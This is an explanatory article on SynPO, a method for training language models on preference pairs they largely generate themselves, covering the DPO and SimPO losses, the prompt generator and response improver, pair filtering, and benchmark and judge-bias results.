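# SynPO: training language models on preference data they generate themselves

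## Preference training and the data it needs

SynPO (synthetic preference optimization) trains a large language model on pairs of better and worse answers that the model has largely produced itself. Dong, Dong and colleagues at Peking University and Microsoft Research describe it in *Self-Boosting Large Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data*, first posted in October 2024 and published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. Synergistic Preference Optimization, an unrelated video-captioning method that Dang, Ye and colleagues introduced in *SynPO* (2025), has the same short name.

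Training a chat model on preferences normally takes many prompts, which are requests that users might type. It also takes many verdicts, from people or from a stronger model, on which of two answers to a prompt is better. Dong and colleagues claim that SynPO removes the need to collect either at large scale. It still starts from seed data, made up of 18,000 prompts and the answers that GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, gave to them, and it uses a separate scoring model to decide which pairs of answers to keep.

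### From example answers to preference pairs

After its initial training, a language model continues text but does not reliably answer requests. Developers usually address this first with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They collect prompts with good answers and train the model to give a higher probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) in those answers. The two models in the SynPO experiments, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, had already gone through SFT on UltraChat-200k, a public set of conversations.

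SFT gives a model answers to imitate but none to avoid. A preference pair provides both, since it consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that it is often easier to get people to compare two answers than to get experts to write good ones.

The older way of using pairs, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has two stages. Developers first train a reward model, which gives every answer a number. They fit it so that the gap between two numbers predicts which answer people pick:

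P(first answer wins) = σ(reward of first − reward of second)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which turns any number into a probability, so a gap of zero gives one half. In the second stage, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from the SFT model. This works, but it requires running several models at once and generating text throughout training.

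Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, gets rid of the separate reward model with a piece of algebra. The penalized objective of the second stage has a known best solution: take the SFT model's probability for each answer, multiply it by e^(reward/β), and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. The constant β sets how strongly the penalty holds the model back. Solving that formula for the reward gives β times the logarithm of a ratio, the new model's probability for the answer over the SFT model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The prediction above uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss that needs nothing except the two models' own probabilities:

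DPO loss = −log σ( β · log(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − β · log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)) )

π is the model in training and π₀ a frozen copy of the SFT model. The loss falls as the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, and training amounts to ordinary optimization over a fixed file of pairs. Qu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LSC-DPO*, still treat DPO as a standard approach.

### The SimPO loss

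SynPO uses a variant of DPO called SimPO. Meng, Xia and Chen, who proposed it in *SimPO* (2024), started from a mismatch. DPO rewards a ratio between two models, but when the finished model writes, the frozen copy is no longer there and only the model's own probabilities count. Among the training pairs that DPO had learned to rank correctly, the rejected answer still had the higher average log-probability in almost half. SimPO drops the frozen copy and uses that average directly. For one pair the loss is

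SimPO loss = −log σ( β · m(chosen) − β · m(rejected) − γ )

where m is the answer's mean log-probability per token and γ is a margin by which the chosen answer has to win. Training minimizes the average of this over all pairs.

Suppose β = 10, γ = 1.6, and the mean token log-probability is −0.9 for the chosen answer and −1.1 for the rejected one, which correspond to typical token probabilities of about 41 and 33 percent. The scaled scores are −9 and −11, so the chosen answer leads by 2. Subtracting γ leaves a margin of 0.4, and the loss, −log σ(0.4), is about 0.51. If the two means were equal, the margin would be −1.6 and the loss about 1.78. The slope of the loss has magnitude σ(−0.4), about 0.40, in the first case and σ(1.6), about 0.83, in the second, so a pair that the model cannot yet tell apart gets about twice as much weight in the gradient as one it already ranks well. Qu and colleagues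 study the same factor in DPO and show how the training signal from a pair weakens as its margin grows.

The loss averages log-probability per token because every token adds a negative number to an answer's total, which makes long answers look improbable merely for being long. If the chosen answer is the longer one, a model trained on totals has to raise the probability of long text in general. When Meng and colleagues trained a model this way, it produced long, repetitive output. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, their Mistral-7B model won 21.5 percent of comparisons with the full loss, 11.9 percent without the averaging, and 16.8 percent with γ at zero. Increasing γ helps up to a point, after which the writing gets worse.

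Dropping the frozen copy saves roughly 20 percent of running time and 10 percent of memory. It also removes the explicit constraint that keeps the trained model close to the starting model. Meng and colleagues saw no collapse when they tuned the settings properly, but they concede that a model trained with SimPO could in principle reach a low loss and still produce degenerate text.

*Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, a 2026 paper, describes results under DPO, SimPO and similar losses as highly sensitive to β and γ, which take substantial resources to tune. Dong and colleagues fix γ at 1.6 and search β over six values from 2 to 12 for every training run. With β at 2 instead of 10, the pair in the example would have a loss of about 1.46. Dong and colleagues also say to minimize the loss but print it without its leading minus sign. Followed literally,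 this would train the model towards the rejected answers, but it is almost certainly a misprint, since their models improve.

SimPO's advantage over DPO is less certain than it looked in 2024. Meng and colleagues reported leads of up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2.0, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review, recommends SimPO as the default for most practitioners. But when Qu and colleagues tested both, SimPO scored half a point higher on Llama3-8B (19.7 against 19.2) and slightly lower on the newer Qwen3-8B (16.8 against 17.2). Another finding in the review matters more for SynPO. In one set of experiments, better preference data brought an 8 percent improvement, while replacing DPO with full reinforcement learning brought 2.5 percent. If that holds generally, improving the preference pairs is more promising than changing the training method.

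### Where the pairs come from

The standard public source of preference data is UltraFeedback, a collection of about 61,000 prompts with answers from a range of models. Dong and colleagues call training on it "manual collection", although GPT-4, not people, decided which answers were better. They object to such data because someone has to gather the prompts and pay for the judgments, and because the collection stays the same size while models improve.

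Two earlier methods let the model supply its own answers, and SynPO's authors compare their method with both.

Sampling-Ranking draws several answers to each prompt from the model and has a scoring model rate them. The highest-rated answer becomes the chosen one and the lowest-rated becomes the rejected one. Meng and colleagues use this method in part of their work, with five answers per prompt and a small scoring model, PairRM. Dong and colleagues also draw five answers per prompt, but repeat the procedure over several rounds. They use PairRM for Mistral-7B and a larger scoring model, ArmoRM, for Llama3-8B.

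Self-Rewarding, which Weizhe Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2024, replaces the outside scorer with the model itself. The model answers a prompt, then grades its own answers in response to a second prompt, and the grades determine the pairs. A model needs some training to grade well, so for this comparison Dong and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo generate 16,000 grading examples in addition to the 18,000 seed examples.

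The SynPO paper makes two criticisms of methods that rank a model's own answers. First, these methods typically use a fixed, existing set of prompts, which limits the range of situations a model can learn from. Second, a score or verdict shows only that one answer beat another, not how either falls short of an ideal answer. The model also never sees answers outside its own range, which hurts weak models most, since the best of five poor answers is probably still poor. SynPO instead trains a copy of the model to rewrite answers and uses the rewritten versions as the chosen answers.

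The second complaint fits what Meng and colleagues found when they applied Sampling-Ranking to a stronger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already tuned heavily. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 26.0 to 44.7 percent in a single pass, so Sampling-Ranking can work very well when the five answers are decent to begin with. The first complaint doesn't affect the comparison, because Dong and colleagues gave both rival methods self-generated prompts too. All the methods also used the SimPO loss and the same amount of training data, so any gap between them comes from how they make and select answers.

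### How LLM judges score open-ended answers

A request for a travel blog post has no single correct answer, so researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that picks the better of two answers or grades one on a scale. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4's verdicts matched people's more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

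They also identified errors that model judges make. When comparing two very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict after the order was swapped in only 65 percent of cases. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 wrongly preferred an answer padded with a reworded copy of its own list 91 percent of the time, compared with about 9 percent for GPT-4. GPT-4 also seemed to favour its own answers, giving them a win rate 10 percent higher than people did, but there was too little data to establish a bias.

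SynPO's main results come from three benchmarks of this kind, all with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 prompts. The model under test and GPT-4 Turbo each answer all of them, and the judge gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average is the win rate, so 50 percent means parity with GPT-4 Turbo. The raw win rate is easy to manipulate. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) moved GPT-4 Turbo's own score from 22.9 to 64.3 percent by asking it to be concise or detailed. Their correction fits a regression that explains the judge's verdicts by which model wrote the answer, how hard the prompt is, and the difference in length between the two answers. They then set the length term to zero and recompute the win rate, which estimates the result if both answers were equally long. Under this length-controlled win rate,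 the same instructions move the score only between 41.9 and 51.6 percent. The ranking of models also comes closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on anonymous answers, with the rank correlation rising from 0.94 to 0.98. The correction doesn't adjust for aspects of style other than length.

Arena-Hard is smaller and harder, with 500 prompts. Li, Chiang and colleagues built it from 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts, as described in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024). They sorted the prompts into topics and had GPT-4 Turbo check each prompt for seven qualities, such as specificity and the need for domain knowledge. They discarded prompts with fewer than six of these qualities and took two from each of 250 topics. The judge compares each answer with one from GPT-4-0314, an older version of GPT-4, in both orders and on a five-point scale. The version used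 for SynPO does not correct for length, and Meng and colleagues suspect that it favours long answers.

Arena-Hard's total scores are more stable than the individual verdicts they average. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, reran the same judge, GPT-4.1, on the same answers to the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0, a later version than SynPO used. The total moved by about one point, but the outcome changed on 21.2 percent of prompts. Most of the changes were on near-ties. On a rerun, 43 percent of exact ties came out differently, compared with about 5 percent of the clearest wins and losses. SynPO's evaluation also used a different judge, so these figures do not apply to it exactly, but they are a reason not to read much into a one-point difference between two rounds of training. They are also relevant to Self-Rewarding, which Yorke did not test, because it uses single verdicts as training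 labels, without averaging over hundreds of prompts to cancel the noise.

MT-Bench tests conversation with 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths and coding. Each question has a follow-up that depends on the first answer. The judge grades each answer out of 10 instead of comparing answers. The benchmark separates models poorly because it has so few questions and such a coarse scale. Li and colleagues took 20 leading models and counted the pairs whose scores differed by more than the margin of error. The share was 22.6 percent on MT-Bench, 83.2 percent on length-controlled AlpacaEval and 87.4 percent on their own Arena-Hard. A change of a tenth of a point on MT-Bench from one round to the next may well be chance.

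## How one round of SynPO works

A round of SynPO starts with the current model and produces a new one. Dong and colleagues generate new prompts, train a response improver, use it to produce preference pairs, and then train the initial model on all the pairs collected so far. In the first round, the current model is the initial model, Mistral-7B or Llama3-8B after SFT. The prompt generator is the only component they train just once, before the first round.

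The vaccine and beekeeping prompts below, with their keywords, answers and scores, are invented illustrations.

### Writing new prompts

The prompt generator is a copy of the initial model that turns three keywords into a user request. To train it, Dong and colleagues take each seed prompt and pick two keywords at random from it and a third, the noise keyword, from a different seed prompt. For the seed prompt "How do vaccines prepare the body for an infection?", the keywords might be "vaccines", "infection" and, from an unrelated prompt about budgeting, "spreadsheet". The generator is trained to reproduce the vaccine prompt from these three words. Because that prompt doesn't mention spreadsheets, the generator learns to leave out a keyword that doesn't fit and still write a natural request.

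The generator's instructions also ask for a correct solution to the question, and its training target contains both the seed prompt and GPT-4 Turbo's answer to it. The later steps use only the question. Asking for a solution may push the generator towards questions that can be answered, but Dong and colleagues do not explain the choice or test its effect.

The keywords for new prompts come from RefinedWeb, a large collection of web text for training language models. Dong and colleagues sample a million paragraphs, draw three keywords from each, and exclude lists that contain personal names or stopwords (very common words such as "the"). Keywords from the same paragraph tend to be related, and sampling many paragraphs gives prompts on many subjects. For example, a paragraph about beekeeping might supply "hive", "winter" and "moisture", from which the generator might write, "Why does moisture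 build up in a hive during winter, and how can a beekeeper prevent it?" The researchers don't add a noise keyword at this stage. Each round uses between 36,000 and 72,000 keyword lists, depending on how much the later filters remove. The paper's main text gives a figure of 50,000 prompts a round.

Preliminary experiments with Llama3 guided this design. GPT-4 Turbo graded each prompt's quality from 1 to 10. To measure variety, Dong and colleagues converted each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and computed the average cosine similarity between prompts. Cosine similarity is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and close to 0 for unrelated ones, so a lower average means more varied prompts.

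| Keywords | Average similarity | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Three noun phrases in random order, trained with noise (the basic design) | 0.0574 | 8.99 |
| Same, trained without noise | 0.0572 | 7.92 |
| Same, in original order | 0.0605 | 9.01 |
| Verb phrases instead of noun phrases | 0.0865 | 8.74 |
| One keyword | 0.0621 | 8.71 |
| Five keywords | 0.0543 | 8.63 |
| Ten keywords | 0.0541 | 7.08 |

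The noise keyword raises quality by more than a point and leaves variety unchanged. Using ten keywords lowers quality by almost two points, presumably because few sensible requests can include all ten. Verb phrases make the prompts noticeably more alike. Most of the other differences are small, and without margins of error, a quality gap of two hundredths of a point is meaningless. The tests also measure only the prompts, so they do not show that a model trained on the higher-rated ones would turn out better.

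SynPO's prompts are also more varied than those in three existing collections. Dong and colleagues sampled 1,000 prompts each from SynPO, UltraFeedback, UltraChat and Self-Instruct, a set that a language model wrote by imitating example instructions. SynPO's prompts had the lowest average embedding similarity, as one would expect when each starts from a different web paragraph. Embeddings largely reflect subject matter, though, so this is weaker evidence that the prompts vary in difficulty or in the kind of task. GPT-4 Turbo's classification of 1,000 SynPO prompts gives some evidence that the tasks vary, since the common intentions included learning, translation, calculation and design.

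### Training the response improver

The hive question has no reference answer, and the current model's own answer may be poor. SynPO uses the response improver to supply a better one.

At the start of each round, the current model answers the seed prompts. Each of its answers can become a training example for the improver. The input is the seed prompt with the current model's answer, and the target is the seed answer. For the vaccine prompt, the improver might receive a correct but vague explanation and learn to output GPT-4 Turbo's explanation instead. The training is ordinary SFT:

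improver loss = −log R(seed answer | seed prompt, current model's answer)

Here R is the probability that the improver assigns to the seed answer. Every example comes with instructions to correct errors, add information, attend more closely to the question and provide "comprehensive detail". Each round trains a new improver from the initial model rather than continuing from the previous round's improver.

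Dong and colleagues give two intuitions for this step, citing earlier work for both. The first is that language models are good at identifying how two bodies of text differ, in this case the model's answers and the seed answers. The second is that improving an existing answer is easier than writing a good one from scratch. One could test the second directly by training a copy of the model to answer the seed prompts without a draft, then using its answers to the new prompts as the chosen ones. Their experiments do not include this comparison.

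Some of the current model's answers may be better than the seed answers, especially in later rounds. Training on those examples would teach the improver to make good answers worse. Dong and colleagues therefore keep an example only if the scoring model rates the seed answer clearly higher. The required gap is 0.20 with PairRM (for Mistral-7B) and 0.02 with ArmoRM (for Llama3-8B). The two scoring models use different scales, so the second threshold isn't necessarily more lenient. As the current model improves, fewer examples should pass, and later improvers presumably learn only from prompts on which the model still does badly. Dong and colleagues do not report how many examples remain.

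One weakness of these examples is that a seed answer is not an edited version of the answer it replaces, because GPT-4 Turbo wrote the seed answers without seeing the model's attempts. A seed answer may have a different structure and different examples even where the original was fine. Dong and colleagues concede that the improver therefore learns some paraphrasing, which they call "inevitable", and that it may alter text substantially. They considered asking a stronger model to write small corrections instead, but decided against it because they wanted to explore how far a model could improve itself, and because such corrections would no longer show the full gap between the model's answers and the seed answers. They do not measure how much of a draft the improver keeps, so it is unclear how far it edits drafts rather than writing new answers in the style of the seed data.

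*SGPO* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2025) uses the option that SynPO rejected. GPT-4 Turbo takes the model's answer and a reference answer, and writes a version that stays close to the model's wording and is no better than the reference. On UltraFeedback prompts, these versions beat the model's original answers in 87 percent of comparisons and the reference answers in 50.5 percent, so the edits were small but clear improvements.

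Lee and colleagues also object to SynPO's use of a separate improver. They argue that it has no access to how the current model produces its answers, and that the two diverge whenever one of them changes. Their method trains a single model to both write answers and improve them. It reached a length-controlled win rate of 25.2 percent with Qwen2.5-7B and 20.6 percent with Llama3-8B, while two variants with a separate improver reached at most 11.6 and 9.4 percent, respectively.

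Lee and colleagues describe one of these variants as resembling SynPO, but it does so only loosely. The variant made a single pass over existing UltraFeedback prompts, used the DPO loss, and had no scoring model to remove bad pairs. SynPO also retrains its improver every round on the current model's latest answers, which should limit the divergence that Lee and colleagues describe. Their method's improver needs a reference answer for every rewrite, whereas SynPO's needs only the prompt and a draft, so it can work on the hive question, for which nobody has written a good answer.

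### Building and filtering the pairs

For each new prompt, Dong and colleagues generate a draft and then the two answers that may form a pair:

draft = current model's answer to the prompt

chosen = improver's rewriting of the draft

rejected = initial model's answer to the prompt

In round one, the current model is still the initial model, so its draft also serves as the rejected answer. Suppose the draft attributes the moisture in the hive to rain and recommends opening the hive every few days to dry it. The improver might rewrite this to explain that the bees give off water vapour, which condenses on the cold lid and drips back onto them, and to recommend insulating the lid and leaving a small vent near the top. The improved version becomes the chosen answer.

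From round two onwards, a model that has already had preference training writes the draft. The draft may mention condensation even before the improver builds on it. But the rejected answer still comes from the initial model, and the draft is not part of the pair. Dong and colleagues' summary of SynPO as training on answers before and after refinement is therefore strictly accurate only for round one.

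SynPO uses the initial model's answers as the rejected ones because each round of preference training starts again from that model. This makes the rejected answers "on-policy", meaning that the model being trained would produce them itself. On-policy answers are more useful because training then lowers the probability of mistakes the model actually makes, rather than ones it would never make.

Published descriptions of this step differ. Lee and colleagues write that both answers in a SynPO pair derive from the current model's outputs, which is wrong for the rejected answer after round one. In the introduction to the ICLR version, Dong and colleagues write that the improver refines the initial model's outputs, but in their method section and Algorithm 1 it refines the current model's. The introduction to the October 2024 preprint refers only to "the model outputs". The method section and the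 algorithm are more reliable because they agree with each other.

*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) presents a later method that, like SynPO, takes the chosen and rejected answers from different sources. It modifies Self-Rewarding so that the two answers come from different stages of the model instead of both coming from the current one. In the first pass reported for each method, it scored 11.3 on Arena-Hard and ordinary Self-Rewarding scored 7.7. This gives some support to using separate sources, although the method still relies on the model's own grades and has no SynPO-style improver.

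Dong and colleagues next use the scoring model to compare the chosen answer with the rejected one. They keep a pair only if the chosen answer scores higher by at least the same threshold as before, 0.20 for PairRM or 0.02 for ArmoRM. For example, if ArmoRM gave the improved hive answer 0.15 and the initial model's answer 0.12, the gap of 0.03 would be enough. They also remove data in which more than 50 percent of the text is repetitive, to guard against model collapse, a loss of quality and variety when models train repeatedly on model output.

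The score filter compares the improver's version with the initial model's answer rather than with the current model's draft, so it can pass a rewrite that is worse than the draft. Suppose the hive question came up in round three, the draft scored 0.17, and the improver's version scored 0.15. The pair would still pass, because the initial model's answer scored 0.12. This could happen more easily in later rounds, when the drafts come from a better model but the improver still starts from the initial one. Dong and colleagues justify the filter by noting that many answers no longer need refining as the model improves, but the filter would have to compare the improver's version with the draft to find those cases.

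Dong and colleagues randomly select 10,000 of the pairs that pass and add them to the training set, so about one prompt in five ends up there. Pairs with the largest score gaps get no priority. The researchers do not report how many pairs pass in each round, which would have shown whether useful pairs become harder to find.

### Training the next model

The training set grows from 10,000 pairs in round one to 40,000 in round four. In each round, Dong and colleagues train the initial model on the whole set with the SimPO loss. The trained model becomes the current model for the next round.

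The final model has therefore been through preference training only once, on 40,000 pairs. None of its weights come from the models trained in the first three rounds. Those models write the drafts that the improver turns into chosen answers, and they answer the seed prompts used to train the next improver. The pairs from round one, including the hive pair if it was added then, are still in the set in round four, so a quarter of the final training set comes from the round with the weakest drafts.

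The procedure needs little human labour but a lot of computation. From round two onwards, each round requires generating roughly 170,000 answers, about 18,000 to the seed prompts and three to each of the 50,000 new prompts. Each round also requires training an improver and then the next model. Training the next model takes up to six runs if the search over β tries every value.

Anyone who wants to reproduce this step has to correct the printed mathematics. In the main text, the objective is to find the parameters θ that minimize an expression, but the expression contains only the probabilities of the previous round's model, so it doesn't depend on θ and there is nothing to optimize. Algorithm 1 instead uses the probabilities of the model being trained and specifies the initial model as the one to optimize. This agrees with the experimental set-up, where Dong and colleagues write that they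 optimize "the initial models again", so they almost certainly restarted from the initial model. Both versions and the conference poster omit the minus sign. Algorithm 1 also lists the sigmoid σ as an adjustable setting, where they evidently meant β.

Dong and colleagues write that the entire training process runs on synthetic data and that they use the seed data only for "validation". This wording understates the seed data's role in what SynPO achieves. Validation data normally means examples that researchers hold back from training and use to check a model or choose its settings. But Dong and colleagues use the seed data to train the prompt generator and, in every round, a new response improver, as they acknowledge when describing the set-up. Only the last step, preference training, uses no seed answers directly, and even there every chosen answer comes from an improver that learned to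 imitate GPT-4 Turbo's answers.

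## Does the model improve itself or learn from GPT-4 Turbo?

SynPO's models improve themselves in the sense that copies of the initial model write all the text used in preference training. But each response improver learned to imitate GPT-4 Turbo's answers, a separate scoring model filtered the pairs, and GPT-4 Turbo evaluated the finished models.

### Win rates by round

The best evidence for SynPO is its lead over the two rival methods. Dong and colleagues report these length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, in percent:

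| Method and model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynPO, Mistral-7B | 6.6 | 13.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 | 34.0 |
| SynPO, Llama3-8B | 5.4 | 10.6 | 23.4 | 28.6 | 32.1 |
| Self-Rewarding, Mistral-7B | 6.6 | 19.5 | 22.4 | 24.6 | 26.1 |
| Self-Rewarding, Llama3-8B | 5.4 | 20.1 | 21.7 | 22.4 | 24.8 |
| Sampling-Ranking, Mistral-7B | 6.6 | 6.5 | 9.3 | 10.6 | 11.6 |
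| Sampling-Ranking, Llama3-8B | 5.4 | 7.2 | 7.7 | 13.8 | 14.2 |

Self-Rewarding is well ahead after one round, probably because it trains directly on the seed answers. Its first-round score on Llama3, 20.1 percent, matches that of SFT on the seed answers alone. Self-Rewarding gains less than 5 points over the next three rounds, while SynPO gains more than 21.

Sampling-Ranking uses the same scoring models as SynPO but has no improver. It ends about 18 points behind SynPO on Llama3 and 22 behind on Mistral, so the scoring models alone cannot explain SynPO's results. SynPO also overtakes training on the full UltraFeedback preference data (21.5 percent for Mistral and 22.0 for Llama3) by round two, using only 20,000 pairs. On Arena-Hard, SynPO's best scores are 24.1 percent for Mistral and 32.5 for Llama3, compared with 21.1 and 25.0 for Self-Rewarding.

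These 2024 results are for small models. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 34.0 percent, just behind Llama-3-70B-Instruct (34.4) and the March 2023 version of GPT-4 (35.3). Later methods scored much higher. *Evolving LLMs' Self-Refinement Capability via Iterative Preference Optimization* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes EVOLVE, which trains one model both to answer requests and to improve its answers. A Llama-3.1-8B model trained this way scored 45.0 percent when it answered directly and 62.3 percent when it first rewrote each answer three times. But EVOLVE is not a purer case of self-improvement than SynPO, because it relies on existing preference data from the UltraFeedback and Tülu 3 collections and on an outside reward model.

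### Learning from the gap within a pair

To explain how a model could improve by training on answers from a copy of itself, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that the difference in quality between two answers can teach a model even when both are weak. SFT trains a model to imitate the chosen answer, including its faults. Preference training reinforces what distinguishes the chosen answer from the rejected one, and the model can develop those differences further than the chosen answer does.

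Their simplest test counted bold headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 per answer. After SFT on answers with three headings, it wrote 4.4. But after DPO training to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two, it wrote 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the preference reduced the average to 1.1. The overshoot confirms that the model learns from the difference between the two answers, but it also shows a risk, because the model learns that difference whether or not it is useful.

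The effect on general quality was much smaller. Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers over those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family, and its average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. SFT on the same answers lowered it to 62.7. In a larger experiment, they paired answers from a 3-billion-parameter model with answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on these pairs matched the results of the Tülu 3 recipe, which uses answers from models of around 70 billion parameters and judgments from GPT-4o.

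Geng and colleagues did not test SynPO, but their account fits one of Dong and colleagues' experiments. Training Llama3 to prefer GPT-4 Turbo's seed answers over the initial model's answers gave a win rate of 11.6 percent. The first round of SynPO, which uses the improver's rewrites as the chosen answers, gave 10.6 percent. The improver's answers are presumably worse than GPT-4 Turbo's, but its pairs were almost as useful, even though SynPO used only 10,000 pairs and the seed data could supply up to 18,000.

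Delta learning makes it plausible that SynPO can work without excellent chosen answers. But it doesn't settle how much of the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers comes from the model itself and how much from GPT-4 Turbo, since the improver learned from GPT-4 Turbo what a better answer looks like.

### What the seed answers achieve alone

Dong and colleagues also trained Llama3 on the seed data in more conventional ways:

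| Training | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (initial model) | 5.4 | 3.1 |
| Preference training with seed answers as chosen | 11.6 | 10.7 |
| SFT on seed answers | 20.1 | 19.7 |
| SFT, then preference training on seed answers | 24.6 | 20.9 |
| Same, with two passes of preference training | 22.4 | 15.0 |
| SynPO, four rounds | 32.1 | 33.6 |

In the fourth row, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on the seed answers and then trained it to prefer those answers over its own new ones. The model gained 19.2 points, compared with 26.7 from SynPO. So at most 7.5 points of SynPO's gain required more than ordinary training on the seed data, and better tuning of that training might have reduced the difference.

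The scores don't show that GPT-4 Turbo supplied 72 percent of the gain and the model the other 28. SynPO never fine-tunes its final model on the seed answers, so its score isn't the 24.6 plus a further gain. The remaining 7.5 points also depend on GPT-4 Turbo, because every improver learned from its answers. One could find out more by rerunning all four rounds with seed answers from a weaker model, or from the initial model itself, but Dong and colleagues do not report such a test.

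The model's contribution is easier to see in the prompts it writes. In a one-round test on Llama3, Dong and colleagues took 20,000 prompts from each of several sources and built preference pairs with SynPO's improver. The self-written prompts gave a win rate of 24.3 percent, compared with 23.8 for UltraFeedback's and 21.7 for Self-Instruct's. The half-point lead over UltraFeedback means little, but the self-written prompts did as well as collected ones and took almost no effort to produce.

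One round of SynPO gives 24.3 percent in this test but 10.6 percent in the main results, and Dong and colleagues do not explain the difference. The amount of data may be the reason. The main experiment used 10,000 pairs in round one, and reached 23.4 percent by round two, with 20,000 pairs. If so, most of the increase between those rounds came from having more pairs, and little from the current model writing better drafts. A single round with 40,000 pairs would show how much the repetition itself contributes, but the paper has no such comparison.

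### An independent rerun

Zeng and colleagues ran SynPO as a baseline for EVOLVE and got a much smaller improvement than the SynPO paper reported. On AlpacaEval 2.0, their Llama-3.1-8B model rose from 17.9 percent to 23.5 in the first round, then fell to 23.1 in the second. On Arena-Hard, it rose from 16.5 to 21.6, then fell to 19.6. In the same experiment, iterative DPO, which repeats DPO on newly collected answers, reached 34.1 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0 after two rounds.

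Zeng and colleagues did not replicate SynPO exactly. They used DPO instead of SimPO, stopped after two rounds, and started from a model already trained on UltraFeedback preferences, which may have used up the easiest gains. Their final score is also close to the 23.4 percent that Dong and colleagues report for Llama3 after two rounds. But they did not reproduce the steep rise in score, which is some reason to doubt that SynPO helps a better starting model nearly as much.

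### Where the scoring models come from

Dong and colleagues write that they filter pairs with a small model or with "the model itself", so that SynPO does not depend on a stronger teacher. They use PairRM for Mistral and the scoring model ArmoRM for Llama3, and they describe ArmoRM as "Llama3 itself".

That description of ArmoRM is misleading. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) explain how they built it. They started from a reward model that several of them had helped make by training Llama-3 8B on preference comparisons. They then added a layer that predicts ratings for 19 qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness, and fitted it to eight datasets. They trained another component on ten datasets of preference pairs to set how much each quality counts for a given prompt. ArmoRM therefore shares an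 architecture and an ancestor with the model that SynPO trains, but it was trained on a great deal of preference data that the initial model was not.

ArmoRM is not clearly a weaker judge than GPT-4 Turbo. On RewardBench, which tests whether a scoring model picks the better of two answers, Wang and colleagues report 89.0 for ArmoRM and 84.2 for GPT-4 Turbo.

PairRM is much smaller, with 0.4 billion parameters, but it also depends on earlier preference data. Hugging Face's *PairRM* (2023), the model's public page, lists six training sets, including Anthropic's hh-rlhf comparisons, Chatbot Arena conversations, and UltraFeedback, whose judgments came from GPT-4. SynPO thus avoids collecting new preference labels partly by relying on many existing ones.

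Dong and colleagues do not report a run without the filtering, so how much it adds is unknown, but they think it matters. On GSM8K, a test of school maths problems, Llama3 rose from 51.9 to 55.7 percent over four rounds while Mistral fell from 34.7 to 31.1. They attribute the difference to ArmoRM being better than PairRM at removing wrong answers.

### GPT-4 Turbo as teacher and judge

When GPT-4 Turbo is the judge, a model might score well just because it has picked up GPT-4 Turbo's style. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured this kind of bias, though not in SynPO.

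In the preference leakage study, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The study fine-tuned separate copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B on each teacher's answers to produce that teacher's students. The teachers then judged the students two at a time. Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student a win rate of 60 percent and Gemini gives that student 40 percent. The average is 50 percent, and GPT-4o's figure is 20 percent above it. The preference leakage score is the mean of this excess for the two judges, each for its own student, so it is a relative measure rather than a difference in win-rate points.

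For Mistral students, the score averaged over the two benchmarks was 23.6 percent with GPT-4o and Gemini as judges, 16.4 percent with Llama and Gemini, and −0.1 percent with GPT-4o and Llama. The Qwen students showed the same pattern. Both high scores involve Gemini, so Gemini may be responsible for much of the bias, which would make the finding less worrying for a GPT judge. The follow-up tests of indirect links and other training methods used only the GPT-4o and Gemini students, so they don't show whether Gemini is responsible.

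Two of those tests resemble parts of SynPO. In one, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a Mistral model on a teacher's answers, had it write its own answers, and trained a new Mistral student on those. The bias remained, at 19.3 percent when the intermediate model answered the same prompts again and 22.3 percent when it answered different ones. SynPO's improver is an intermediate model of this kind. The other test replaced SFT with DPO, and the bias dropped to 5.2 percent. SynPO also ends with preference training, but the teachers in the DPO test only picked the better of two answers they hadn't written. SynPO's chosen answers derive from GPT-4 Turbo's writing, so the bias could well be larger than 5.2 percent.

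Much of the leakage seems to come from surface features. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their distinctive style, the score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5 to 9.0 percent. The bias was strongest for the smallest student models and for subjective questions. SynPO's main results also come from small models answering open-ended requests.

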